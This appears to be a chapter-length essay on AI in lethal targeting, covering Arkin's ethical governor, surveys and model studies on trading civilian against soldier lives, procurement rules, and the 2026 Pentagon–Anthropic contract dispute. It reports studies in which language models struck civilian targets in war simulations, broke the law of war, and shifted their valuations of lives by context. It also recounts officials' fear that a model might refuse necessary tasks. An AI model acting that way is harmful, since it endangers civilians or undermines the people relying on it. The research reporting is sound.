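Ronald Arkin, who argued that robots can afford to hold fire when soldiers cannot, also proposed a way to keep them within the law. In *Governing Lethal Behavior* he described an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It is a separate program between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. The process has six steps:

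1. Before the mission, a person authorises lethal force, establishes that it is militarily necessary and accepts responsibility.
2. The governor checks whether the evidence identifies the target with enough certainty. If not, the robot holds fire.
3. It tests the attack against a list of prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, the robot asks friendly troops to take a prisoner.
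4. It looks for an obligation, meaning an order or rule that requires the attack. Without one, the robot holds fire even if the attack would be permissible.
5. It runs the proportionality algorithm.
6. If an acceptable method remains, the robot attacks and reports the result.

The proportionality algorithm takes as input the target, its military necessity and the surroundings. It goes through every combination of available weapon, aiming method and release position, and estimates the harm each would cause. It discards any combination that breaks a rule or whose harm is too great for the target's military necessity. It then picks the remaining combination that causes the least collateral damage, or has the robot hold fire if none remains.

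Arkin based this step partly on Walzer's principle that soldiers must actively try to reduce civilian harm, not just avoid intending it. Another component compares the harm a strike caused with the robot's estimate, and disables weapons as the unexpected harm adds up. In 2009 Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan tested a prototype in simulation. In one case, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the rules protected the site.

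A valuable enough target can outweigh a penalty but not a prohibition. Requiring an obligation before the system can fire also makes holding fire the default, which none of the reward functions above does. But the governor can only apply its rules to the data it gets from sensors and databases. At Minab, a check for schools would have missed a school that was recorded as a naval facility.

### Whether a program can compute proportionality

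Critics of the governor object mainly that it treats military necessity and advantage as things a program can score. The roboticist Noel Sharkey argued in 2008 that no sensor can measure them and that there is no accepted metric for comparing them with suffering. The committee that reviewed NATO's Kosovo bombing in 2000 thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the same relative weights to military advantage and civilian injury.

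Advantage also changes faster than a table of scores. A bridge may be vital in the morning, when enemy tanks have to cross it, and nearly worthless by evening. A program could track some of this, such as the position of the tanks, but much of the bridge's value depends on what commanders on both sides plan to do next.

Arkin answers that robots should be compared with human soldiers, who also make these judgements, often badly, when they are frightened, tired and angry. A robot need not be perfect to do better. This standard is fair for identifying targets, because investigators can often establish the truth afterwards and count the mistakes. It is much harder to apply to proportionality, because there is no agreed right answer by which to judge either the soldier or the robot.

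The objection is weaker when applied to the algorithm's choice of attack method. Suppose a target can be destroyed with a large bomb, which is expected to kill 8 civilians, a small missile from the north, which is expected to kill 2, or the same missile from the east, which is expected to kill 1. All three are equally likely to succeed and equally safe for the attackers. The program can pick the third without a value for the target. The duty of precaution requires this choice, which depends on estimates of harm but not on a score for military advantage. A value for the target is needed only to decide whether destroying it justifies one civilian death, and the program cannot supply that value.

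In Arkin's design, people supply the military necessity, so the governor does not calculate it. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher similarly suggested in 2013 that an army could set a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target in advance, choosing cautious figures and adjusting them as the campaign changed. This is also a casualty cut-off, and it has the same weakness. If the maximum for a tank is two civilians, the program will treat a tank in a repair yard like one that is about to fire on a hospital, unless someone changes the figure in time.

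A limit on expected civilian harm does less damage if it can only block attacks. The program refuses any attack above the limit, and a person still has to judge every attack below it. If the limit is too low, the army loses some lawful strikes, and if it is too high, a person can still reject the attacks it lets through. That protection depends on how much time the person has to judge each attack. An officer with 20 seconds per target will in effect approve whatever the program lets through.

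## How people and language models weigh the same deaths

Arkin's governor and the limits that Schmitt and Thurnher proposed both need numbers that people supply. A designer who didn't want to choose those numbers alone could describe strikes to officers, lawyers or the public, ask how many civilian deaths each strike would justify, and train a system to reproduce the answers. Asking a language model would be quicker, because it has already learned from a vast amount of human writing and can answer thousands of such questions in a day. Researchers have asked both people and models questions of this kind, and the answers give some idea of the weights a system would learn from them.

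### Officers and scholars

De Wijze, Statman and colleagues tested how reliably people apply the proportionality rule in *Unreliable Protection* (2020). According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who work on the law or ethics of war, 234 US and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Participants read two wartime scenarios and judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

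The experts did not agree and could not supply what the researchers had hoped to find. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, described this as a coefficient that converts the military value of an attack into a permitted number of civilian deaths. In the scoring formula, ignoring the other terms, an attack is worthwhile if V is greater than b × C, so the coefficient is 1/b.

A designer could still average the experts' answers, but the result would depend on the type of average. Suppose five experts would accept at most 0, 2, 5, 20 and 100 civilian deaths for the same target. The mean is about 25 and the median is 5. A system that learned the mean would permit a strike expected to kill 20 civilians, which three of the five experts would reject.

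Israeli officers also tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers. Among both officers and academics, Americans and non-Americans differed in how much they agreed among themselves. But questionnaire answers are a poor guide to what an army will do under attack. Three years after the study appeared, the Israeli military reportedly raised its limits on civilian casualties sharply for the war in Gaza.

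Experts can disagree about how much harm is acceptable and still respond sensibly to the facts. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment on targeted killings with 331 lawyers and legal academics, found that their judgements of proportionality responded to facts that ought to matter. A system might therefore learn from experts that a more important target justifies more harm, without learning how much more. That would help it rank targets but wouldn't set a limit on harm. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article on the 2020 results, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concludes instead that the rule should focus on what an army does before deciding to attack and how it investigates afterwards.

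### Two hundred villagers or five soldiers

In August 2014, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino showed invented news stories about a US operation in Afghanistan to a large, representative sample of Americans. They describe the results on the website OpenGlobalRights. In one story, the Taliban have a chemical weapons laboratory in a village. Artillery would kill 200 villagers without endangering US troops. A house-to-house assault would kill no villagers but between 5 and 50 US soldiers, depending on the version.

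When the assault would kill 5 soldiers, 50.5% of respondents preferred it to the artillery. When it would kill 50, nearly three-quarters preferred the artillery. Someone who chooses the artillery to save 5 soldiers acts as though one soldier's life were worth at least 40 civilian lives, and someone who chooses the assault even though 50 soldiers would die acts as though it were worth at most 4. Different people read the different versions, but if the groups were otherwise alike, this ratio was above 40 for about half of Americans, between 4 and 40 for a quarter, and below 4 for a quarter, so the median was close to 40. About three-quarters of these respondents would choose plan A over plan B, which requires a ratio of only 3.33.

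These ratios are too high if respondents had other reasons to dislike the assault, such as doubt that soldiers could clear a village without killing any residents. Even so, a system that learned the median answer would be far from Luban's limit of one life for one life.

The other two experiments offered a choice between a small air strike with a 45% chance of destroying the target and a large one with a 90% chance. When the target was a meeting of Taliban leaders, the small strike would kill 20 civilians and the large one 200. Support for the large strike was over 20% lower when the leaders were low-ranking, so respondents took the target's importance into account. But 44% still chose it after reading that killing the low-ranking leaders would have little effect on the war. They accepted 180 more civilian deaths for an extra 45% chance of success, which implies that they valued killing the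 leaders at 400 or more civilian lives. Few of them can have done this calculation, and many may have preferred the large strike because it was likely to succeed.

In the last experiment, the large strike would kill 500 civilians. Support for it did not fall when respondents read that US forces would deliberately hit homes to send a signal to other villages, and nearly two-thirds still chose it. The legal principle of distinction forbids such an attack whatever it achieves. A designer who trained a system on these answers would need to add that principle as a separate constraint, because the system would not learn it from the public.

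### Testing several considerations at once

Dill and Schubiger, in *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, reached a more favourable view of the public. In August 2017 they asked 3,000 US adults to choose between pairs of attacks in an invented country, Esor. They randomly varied the target, the number of civilian deaths and other features to isolate the effect of each.

Respondents were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to choose an attack if it targeted a military commander or a military power plant instead of a civilian member of the government. They were 31 points less likely to choose an attack expected to kill 2,000 or more civilians than one expected to kill two at most, and 20 points more likely to choose an attack if it would make a crucial contribution to victory. Civilians may have counted for so much partly because these attacks put no American soldiers at risk.

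Respondents also compared strategies for the whole war, and they gave much more weight to each American casualty than to each civilian one. Three million civilian casualties reduced support by about 20 points, roughly as much as 20,000 US military casualties did. Measured from the lowest figures on each scale, 3,000 civilian and 200 military casualties, the ratio is about 151 civilian casualties to one US military casualty.

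This ratio depends heavily on the numbers Dill and Schubiger offered. Three million was the highest of four civilian figures, each ten times the one before. If respondents reacted mainly to seeing the highest figure, a scale ending at 300,000 could have produced the same 20-point drop and a ratio of 15.

The number of enemy soldiers' casualties did not affect which strategy people chose. When respondents rated each strategy separately, they rated it slightly higher with 200,000 enemy casualties than with 200. The scoring formula would therefore give enemy casualties zero or slightly positive weight, much as existing law does.

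Dill and Schubiger found no clear support for proportionality, because civilian deaths reduced people's approval of an attack just as much when the attack contributed more to victory. But someone who used the scoring formula would show the same pattern, because the formula deducts b for each civilian death regardless of the target's value, and a more valuable target starts with more points. The finding is therefore compatible with people weighing harm against advantage, as Sagan and Valentino's respondents did when they took the leaders' rank into account.

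### Differences among the people who answer

Later work suggests that the answers vary with the respondents' country and politics. *Inconstant Care* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2023) found that Israelis were significantly more likely than Americans or Britons to protect their own soldiers at the expense of foreign civilians. The paper links this to stronger nationalism in Israel and to a belief that Israeli soldiers have not consented to risk their lives. Yet in the 2020 study, Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers. These results are compatible because the officers weighed civilian deaths against the value of an attack, while the citizens weighed them against soldiers' lives. A designer who wanted a system to reflect "Israeli values" would draw different conclusions from the two studies.

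In experiments reported by PsyPost (2026), right-leaning respondents accepted more civilian deaths than left-leaning ones. The gap persisted in a study run during the outbreak of the Israel–Hamas war in 2023. People's own moral values explained the gap better than their beliefs about what their political group expected.

Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2021), in *What I don't know can hurt you*, asked 2,204 people in five experiments whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous enemy target if the bomb would also kill a bystander. Participants found the death more acceptable when nobody knew who the bystander was. The law requires the opposite, because it presumes that people whose status is in doubt are civilians. A system trained on answers like these participants' would give too little weight to unidentified people, who are most of the people in aerial video.

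Surveys may also shape the attitudes they measure. In *Breaking Bad?*, Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen tested whether experiments that ask Americans to consider violating the laws of war affect their sensitivity to those laws or their understanding of what the laws say. If so, a designer who collected thousands of judgements from the same panel to train a system could change the panel's attitudes in the process.

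### Exchange rates between lives in language models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used forced choices to infer what language models value. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of lives in one country or another, and fitted a model of this form to the choices:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

Here μ is the utility of an outcome, σ measures how much the model's choices about it vary, and Φ converts the gap in utility into a probability. Equal utilities give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 76% if both σ values are 1.

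To get an exchange rate, they fitted a logarithmic curve for each good, such as lives in a particular country:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

N is the number of units, and a and b are fitted to the model's choices. If two countries have the same a, then N₁ lives in the first are worth as much as N₂ lives in the second when

N₁ ÷ N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁) ÷ a).

On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in the United States significantly below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

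The rate depends on how strongly a model responds to numbers as well as on how it ranks countries. Suppose b₂ exceeds b₁ by 0.5. If a is 0.5, one life in the second country is worth 2.7 in the first. If a is 0.25, it is worth 7.4, although the model's preference between one life in each country hasn't changed. A model that hardly distinguishes saving ten people from saving a hundred will therefore appear to have extreme national preferences. The logarithm also gives the step from 10 lives to 100 the same value as the step from 1 to 10, whereas the scoring formula counts every death equally.

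Mazeika and colleagues checked that the utilities stayed coherent when they translated or rephrased the questions or added unrelated text. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues changed the task instead. They asked five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between the same 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The outcomes included preventing one death in each of seven regions. Each model made 122,500 choices.

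The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in different contexts. Exchange rates were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. When Claude was writing a school essay, for six of the seven regions it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there. In three of the other four contexts, it didn't do so for any region.

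A shift of this size could reverse a military recommendation. A model that valued a soldier's life at 2.5 civilian lives in one context would favour plan B. If another context multiplied that ratio by 2.47, to about 6.2, the model would favour plan A. Trhlik and colleagues did not compare soldiers with civilians or use a military context, so their study does not show how much such a ratio would change in a military headquarters.

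Some of the largest shifts may come from how the rates are calculated. Trhlik and colleagues divide one outcome's utility by another's to get each rate, with "no change" set at zero. If the second utility falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while the first stays at 2, the rate doubles from 10 to 20, although neither preference has changed much. Their comparison of human lives with $1 million mostly avoids this problem, and the typical shift there was a factor of 1.84.

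Rewording a question seems to affect models' answers less than changing the task. In a related experiment on how models rank countries, Trhlik and colleagues found significant differences in 10% of comparisons when they paraphrased the question for one of the models, Llama 3.3, and in 37% when they changed the task. The models may have different preferences in different contexts, or they may be predicting what each kind of reader wants, but in either case a commander would receive different advice depending on the task.

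### Refusing an order and choosing a target

Models handle military decisions very differently depending on how the test is set up. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help violating the law of armed conflict, for instance by targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests. GPT-4o was among the best, refusing over 98%.

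Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, simulated 90 air conflicts without asking the model for anything unlawful. In each conflict, the same model ran six fictional nations, and each nation chose three actions a turn for 14 turns. The 30 available actions ranged from diplomacy to strikes on military, civilian and "dual-use" targets such as railway stations. Drinkall gave each type of civilian and dual-use target a fixed casualty value, averaged from three real attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital.

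| Model | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | Average casualty value, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | about 1 in 6 | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about 1 in 3 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 3.47 | about 2 in 3 | 24.9 | 37.4 |

GPT-4o, which almost never agreed to an explicit request for an unlawful attack, attacked civilian targets in about a third of its simulations. One reason is that each simulation allowed 252 actions, which gave it many opportunities. Another is that the attacks came in clusters, a pattern that a test made up of separate questions would miss. For all three models, simulations with any civilian strikes averaged about five, calculated by dividing the first column by the share of simulations in the second.

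The average casualty value also rose as the conflicts went on. Each type of target had a fixed value, so the models moved towards more harmful types of target. The choice of model mattered more than where the conflict took place (the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East). LLaMA was significantly more likely than either of the other models to strike a civilian target at least once in a simulation. Only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini in the number of such strikes was statistically significant.

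Drinkall notes that half of the available actions were military, which may have encouraged aggression. The study also had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether officers would have done better in the same game. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. The strongest commercial models mostly complied with the law, while small models designed to run on battlefield hardware broke it in nearly 70% of cases. Asking models to reason step by step reduced violations. Withholding information made performance much worse, as did compressing a model to fit on battlefield hardware. An army could therefore approve a large model based on its test results and then field a compressed version that behaves much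 less lawfully.

*WARBENCH* includes preserving one's own forces in its score for decision quality, alongside target selection, timing and the use of resources. It measures legal compliance separately, as the share of decisions that break no rule. On that measure, an unlawful strike that kills one civilian counts the same as one that kills a hundred, and a lawful strike scores no higher for killing fewer. Two experts in military law labelled each scenario, but the disagreement in the 2020 study suggests that a different pair might have labelled some of them differently on proportionality.

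### Whom the surveys leave out

Even perfect agreement among respondents would not show that a weight is right. If every American surveyed had valued a US soldier at 40 Afghan civilians, their answers would have been consistent, but every respondent would still have shared the soldier's nationality. *Weighing Lives in War*, another survey experiment about a fictional US operation in Afghanistan, found that Americans were significantly more willing to accept the collateral deaths of foreign civilians than of American ones. Margalit and Walzer would call that partiality a mistake, while Kasher and Yadlin would defend some of it, and surveying more Americans cannot settle their dispute.

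The Afghans in these experiments appear only as casualties. *A Matter of Principle* (Dill, Myers and Schubiger, 2026) comes closer to considering the local population's views, because it examines whether their consent to a military intervention affects American support for it. But the respondents were again Americans, who only read about that consent.

Including the villagers could change the result substantially. Suppose 1,000 Americans and 1,000 villagers each choose between the artillery and the assault, in which 5 soldiers would die. If 50% of the Americans and 95% of the villagers choose the assault, it wins by 1,450 votes to 550. The villagers' votes would not prove the assault right either, because the villagers have as strong an interest in the outcome as the soldiers' compatriots do. But leaving them out is also a decision about whose interests count.

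Language models learn from human writing that represents some groups much better than others, and developers then train them further towards the answers the developers want, so the models do not provide an independent opinion. A model that gives the same ratio as the American public may have learned that ratio from American texts, and the forced choices do not show whether a different ratio would be an improvement.

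A designer could instead use the disagreement to decide when a person should choose. Suppose acceptable ratios run from 1, as Luban proposes, to 40, the approximate median in Sagan and Valentino's survey. If one plan scores best at every ratio in that range, the software can recommend it without settling which ratio is right. The better-scoring plan switches between A and B at a ratio of 3.33, so the software should show a commander both sets of expected deaths instead of a single score.

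## Requirements, budgets and contract terms in procurement

Procurement, the process of specifying, testing and buying equipment, settles part of the trade-off between protecting soldiers and protecting civilians years before anyone plans an attack. A commander will see expected deaths among both soldiers and civilians only if the army asked for that display when it bought the software. Commanders will likewise have sensors that can tell a farmer from a fighter, smaller warheads, and alerts that hold up a strike until someone has dealt with them only if the army asked for them.

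### From a need to a design

A purchase begins with a stated need, such as protecting convoys from ambush. Officials turn the need into measurable requirements, a supplier designs a system to meet them, and testers check the result before the buyer accepts it. In US practice the most important requirements are key performance parameters. Each has a threshold value, which is the least the buyer will accept. Many also have an objective value, which AcqNotes' *Key Performance Parameter* defines as a desired level that would make the system significantly more useful. If a system misses a threshold, the Pentagon may rethink or cancel the programme.

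A threshold is a constraint, and a supplier can trade away anything that has no threshold to save money. Suppose an army wants a camera system that warns convoys of attackers, and its only requirement is that the system find 95% of them. A bidder has three versions:

| Version | Extra cost per vehicle | Attackers found, of 100 | Bystanders wrongly flagged, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic camera, strict setting | $0 | 90 | 100 |
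| Basic camera, loose setting | $0 | 95 | 400 |
| Better camera | $20,000 | 95 | 100 |

The strict setting fails the requirement. The other two versions pass, so the bidder will offer the cheaper one. That version finds five more attackers than the strict setting but flags 300 more bystanders, or 60 for each extra attacker. Nobody at the army decided that this was a fair exchange. If the army also set a maximum false-alarm rate of 1%, only the better camera would qualify.

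Testing can hide a system's false alarms. If the testers hire actors to play attackers but nobody to play shopkeepers, they will measure how often the system misses an attacker but never see it mistake a shopkeeper for one.

### The mandatory parameters

In 2004, when roadside bombs were killing US troops in thinly armoured vehicles in Iraq, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set key performance parameters for force protection and survivability in crewed systems that would face such threats. In June 2005, the Joint Staff issued a policy to carry out this order. *Force Protection and Personnel Casualties Guidance 3.0*, from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), lists that policy among its references. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then included both parameters in their 2007 manual for setting requirements, *CJCSM 3170.01C*.

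The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Manual for the Operation of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System* (2018) cut the mandatory parameters to the four it described as statutory: energy, system survivability, force protection and sustainment. Parameters for training and for connecting to networks were no longer mandatory. Protection of civilians near the fighting was neither one of the four nor one of the parameters the manual dropped.

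The force protection parameter covers some civilians. According to AcqNotes' *Force Protection Key Performance Parameter*, it concerns hostile actions against "friendly personnel, military and civilian", which includes a civilian mechanic who works for the army but not a family living beside the road. Another law, on live-fire testing, reinforces the parameter by requiring testers to fire realistic munitions at crewed systems and pay particular attention to user casualties.

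The asymmetry is smaller for AI than the list suggests, because the Pentagon could buy a drone with no mandatory parameter for protecting anyone. Force protection was mandatory only for crewed systems, and *Survivability and Susceptibility*, a chapter of acquisition guidance, says only that the survivability parameter "may be applicable" to uncrewed ones.

A programme could also set parameters beyond those on the mandatory list. US policy on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, shows that a buyer can set a numerical limit on a danger to civilians. In 2008 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, ordered that from 2019 US forces use only cluster munitions that leave no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. Unexploded bomblets kill farmers and children for years after a war, though they also endanger troops who advance across the same ground. In 2017, with the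 deadline close and too few replacements available, the Pentagon dropped the requirement rather than give up its older cluster munitions, and let commanders keep using them.

### The 2025 reform

The Pentagon has since abolished the system that administered the mandatory parameters. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025) reports that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the change in August 2025 to get new technology to the troops faster. A November version, the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), gives the Joint Staff 120 days to rescind the manuals. Each military service now determines its own requirements, and the Joint Staff validates only what the law expressly requires it to. The central council that used to approve requirements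 now ranks the military's most urgent operational problems.

The memo mentions neither force protection nor civilian harm. The duty to set parameters for soldiers' safety is statutory, so only Congress can end it. No such statute backed civilian protection, and whether it appears in a requirement now depends on the service and the programme manager. The memo tells programme managers to ask whether they are speeding up delivery.

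There is also a humanitarian case for speed in procurement, because a slow process delays more accurate sensors and smaller bombs as well as armour.

### Weapons reviews and the rules on autonomy

Another part of the buying process, the legal review of new weapons, does consider civilians. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances, and the United States does similar reviews as a matter of policy. US reviewers ask whether the weapon is designed to cause superfluous injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether any specific rule bans it. These are yes-or-no questions, so two missiles that can both be aimed properly both pass, even if one typically kills half as many bystanders. The review gives the buyer no reason to choose the safer one.

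Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires that they allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains. A commander can satisfy the directive without approving each shot, by studying the area, deciding to launch the weapon and then letting it choose its own targets. The directive also calls for realistic testing, senior approval and designs that minimise the chance of unintended engagements. It defines such engagements to include "unacceptable" collateral damage but gives no figure for what is acceptable.

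Britain's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers all military AI, not only weapons. It puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022. Under the first, officials should consider everyone a system affects, including civilians and the targets of military action. This is broader than the proportionality rule, which does not count harm to enemy combatants. Project teams have to assess ethical risks, and senior officers have to answer for them. But JSP 936, too, prescribes a process and lets the people running it decide what false-alarm rate or number of deaths is tolerable.

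There is good reason not to set one number for every system, because a false-alarm rate of 1% might be excellent in a device that jams drones but appalling in one that shoots people. A rule could still require every programme to set its own number and test against it. Congress took this approach with the force protection parameter, without prescribing a thickness of armour.

### Leaving civilian protection to commanders

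Many officers and lawyers would say that requirements are the wrong place for civilian protection. The harm a bomb does depends mostly on where it is dropped, and its designers cannot know whether that will be a desert or a market. Armour, by contrast, protects a crew wherever the vehicle goes. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force, can change overnight, while a new design takes years. A restriction built into a weapon might also stop it from firing in an emergency when firing would be lawful and would save a town.

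This argument is convincing for bombs and trucks, but much less so for software that identifies targets, estimates casualties or ranks options, because the judgements that matter to civilians are built into the software. A commander ordered to verify every target still needs a program that shows how old its information is. Commanders also cannot use a smaller warhead if the army never bought one, whatever the rules of engagement require.

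Soldiers' safety also depends on orders, since a convoy can be ordered to take another road or travel at night. Congress still insisted on measurable protection in the vehicles.

### What the Pentagon pays to save a soldier

Spending shows how far a buyer will go beyond the minimum. After 2007 the Pentagon spent more than $40 billion on mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2013 the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan published an estimate of the added cost of the Army's armoured vehicles per death avoided. They used military records to compare deaths in units before and after they changed vehicles.

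In Rohlfs and Sullivan's preferred estimates, replacing infantry units' lightly protected vehicles with moderately armoured ones cost less than $7.5 million per life saved, the limit they used for a worthwhile safety measure. Going from moderate armour to the heaviest, mine-resistant vehicles did not noticeably reduce deaths further, so they judged it a poor use of money.

The second result is harder to trust than the first. If commanders sent the heaviest vehicles down the most dangerous roads, deaths might have stayed level because the armour offset the greater threat. The result is also weak evidence of how highly officials valued soldiers, because they placed the orders before anyone could do the calculation. They also had to consider morale and public opinion, as did the Air Force officers who wanted an ejection capsule.

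There seems to be no published estimate of this kind for civilians, though the same method would apply. In the convoy example, fitting better cameras to 1,000 vehicles costs $20 million. An army that would pay $7.5 million to save one soldier, and that valued civilians equally, should buy the cameras if it expects them to save at least 2.7 civilians over the vehicles' lifetime. But Rohlfs and Sullivan could count dead soldiers from military records, whereas a civilian estimate would have to rely on records that miss many of the dead.

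Comparing budgets doesn't reliably show how much weight the Pentagon gives to civilian harm. Even before the cuts, its civilian-protection work cost a tiny fraction of the $40 billion for vehicles, but much of the money that spares civilians is elsewhere in the budget. For example, the military buys guided bombs mainly for their accuracy, which also reduces bystander deaths, and no one knows how much of their price should count as civilian protection.

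### Speed as a requirement for AI

In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026) set out what it wants from the AI it buys in a six-page strategy memo. The memo orders the department to become an "AI-first" force and measures progress largely by speed. Officials must report each month on how quickly the seven leading projects deploy their systems. Suppliers should be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, which the department calls "a primary procurement criterion". A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute.

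The memo explicitly tells the department to treat delay as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". It does not define alignment, which usually means how reliably an AI system does what its designers and users intend. The Navy later adopted the same trade-off in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The headline of Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes the Pentagon's strategy as leaving out ethics.

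The Pentagon argues that AI is a race and that the side with older models will lose battles and soldiers. That could be true, and a slow rollout can also lead to civilian deaths if the new model is better at recognizing a school. But the memo compares the risk of moving slowly with the risk of poor alignment, with no estimate of either and no indication of who would bear them. A badly aligned targeting model might cause strikes on its own side or on bystanders. The word "civilian" appears in the memo only once, in reference to the department's own employees.

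The 30-day target limits how much testing anyone can do. If a model makes no serious errors in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a serious error, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each answer, the larger test takes 5,000 hours, or a month's work for about 31 people. A bank of cases that experts have already judged would make the test much faster, since a computer could score many of the new model's answers. The Pentagon would have to pay for that bank and keep it secret from suppliers, who could otherwise train their models on it.

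The strategy does set one standard for what models produce. It orders benchmarks for "model objectivity", also as a primary criterion, on the grounds that models tuned to a social ideology are untruthful. So the department is willing to test a model's answers before buying it, but it has not asked for an equivalent benchmark of false alarms or predicted civilian harm.

### Any lawful use

The memo also bars suppliers from setting their own limits on lawful uses of their AI. It requires every contract for AI services to include the phrase "any lawful use" within 180 days (by early July 2026). Before that deadline, the demand led to a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

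Anthropic was one of four companies, with Google, OpenAI and xAI, to win Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic's terms for the department already permitted uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025, the department asked it to drop every remaining restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Both were only written terms, because the company could not see how the department used Claude or technically prevent a use.

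Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, justified the second limit by telling the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He accepts that such weapons may prove critical to national defence. The company also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law did not anticipate.

The department mainly objected to a supplier having any say. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception. That objection is serious if missiles are already on their way to a base. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports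 identify as the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael feared that the company might make its software stop working. The district court found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept, but it refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage military systems. In their posts, both men justified this by citing the danger to American soldiers. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's terms would never outweigh "the lives of American troops on the battlefield". Neither post mentioned the people an unreliable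 weapon might kill by mistake, some of whom could be American troops.

The Pentagon and Anthropic were closer on autonomous weapons than they sounded. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that it did not want to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". But under directive 3000.09, a commander's decision to launch can be enough involvement, even if the weapon then chooses whom to attack. Anthropic's limit applied to such weapons. Neither side has published an estimate of how many soldiers would die because of the limit, or how many people Claude would wrongly kill without it.

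The limit also did not cover most of the targeting process. During the war with Iran, Maven and Claude processed intelligence, suggested coordinates and ranked targets, according to Foreign Policy In Focus. People approved the strikes, so this was not autonomous warfare, and the surveillance clause protected only Americans. Iranians near a wrongly listed target would therefore have been no safer under Anthropic's terms than under "any lawful use".

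### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued under two statutes and has won one case and lost the other. On 27 August 2026 the district court in California set aside the designation made under the older law. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing, and shown no real basis for fearing sabotage. Michael had written "we are very close here" to Amodei the day after the formal designation, and agencies went on working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, took the opposing side for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, arguing that the military is left uncertain what critical software will do when its supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

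A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's other designation, made under a broader 2018 law. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse necessary tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority read the 2018 law as not requiring a bad motive. The judges left it to the president and the secretary to "determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

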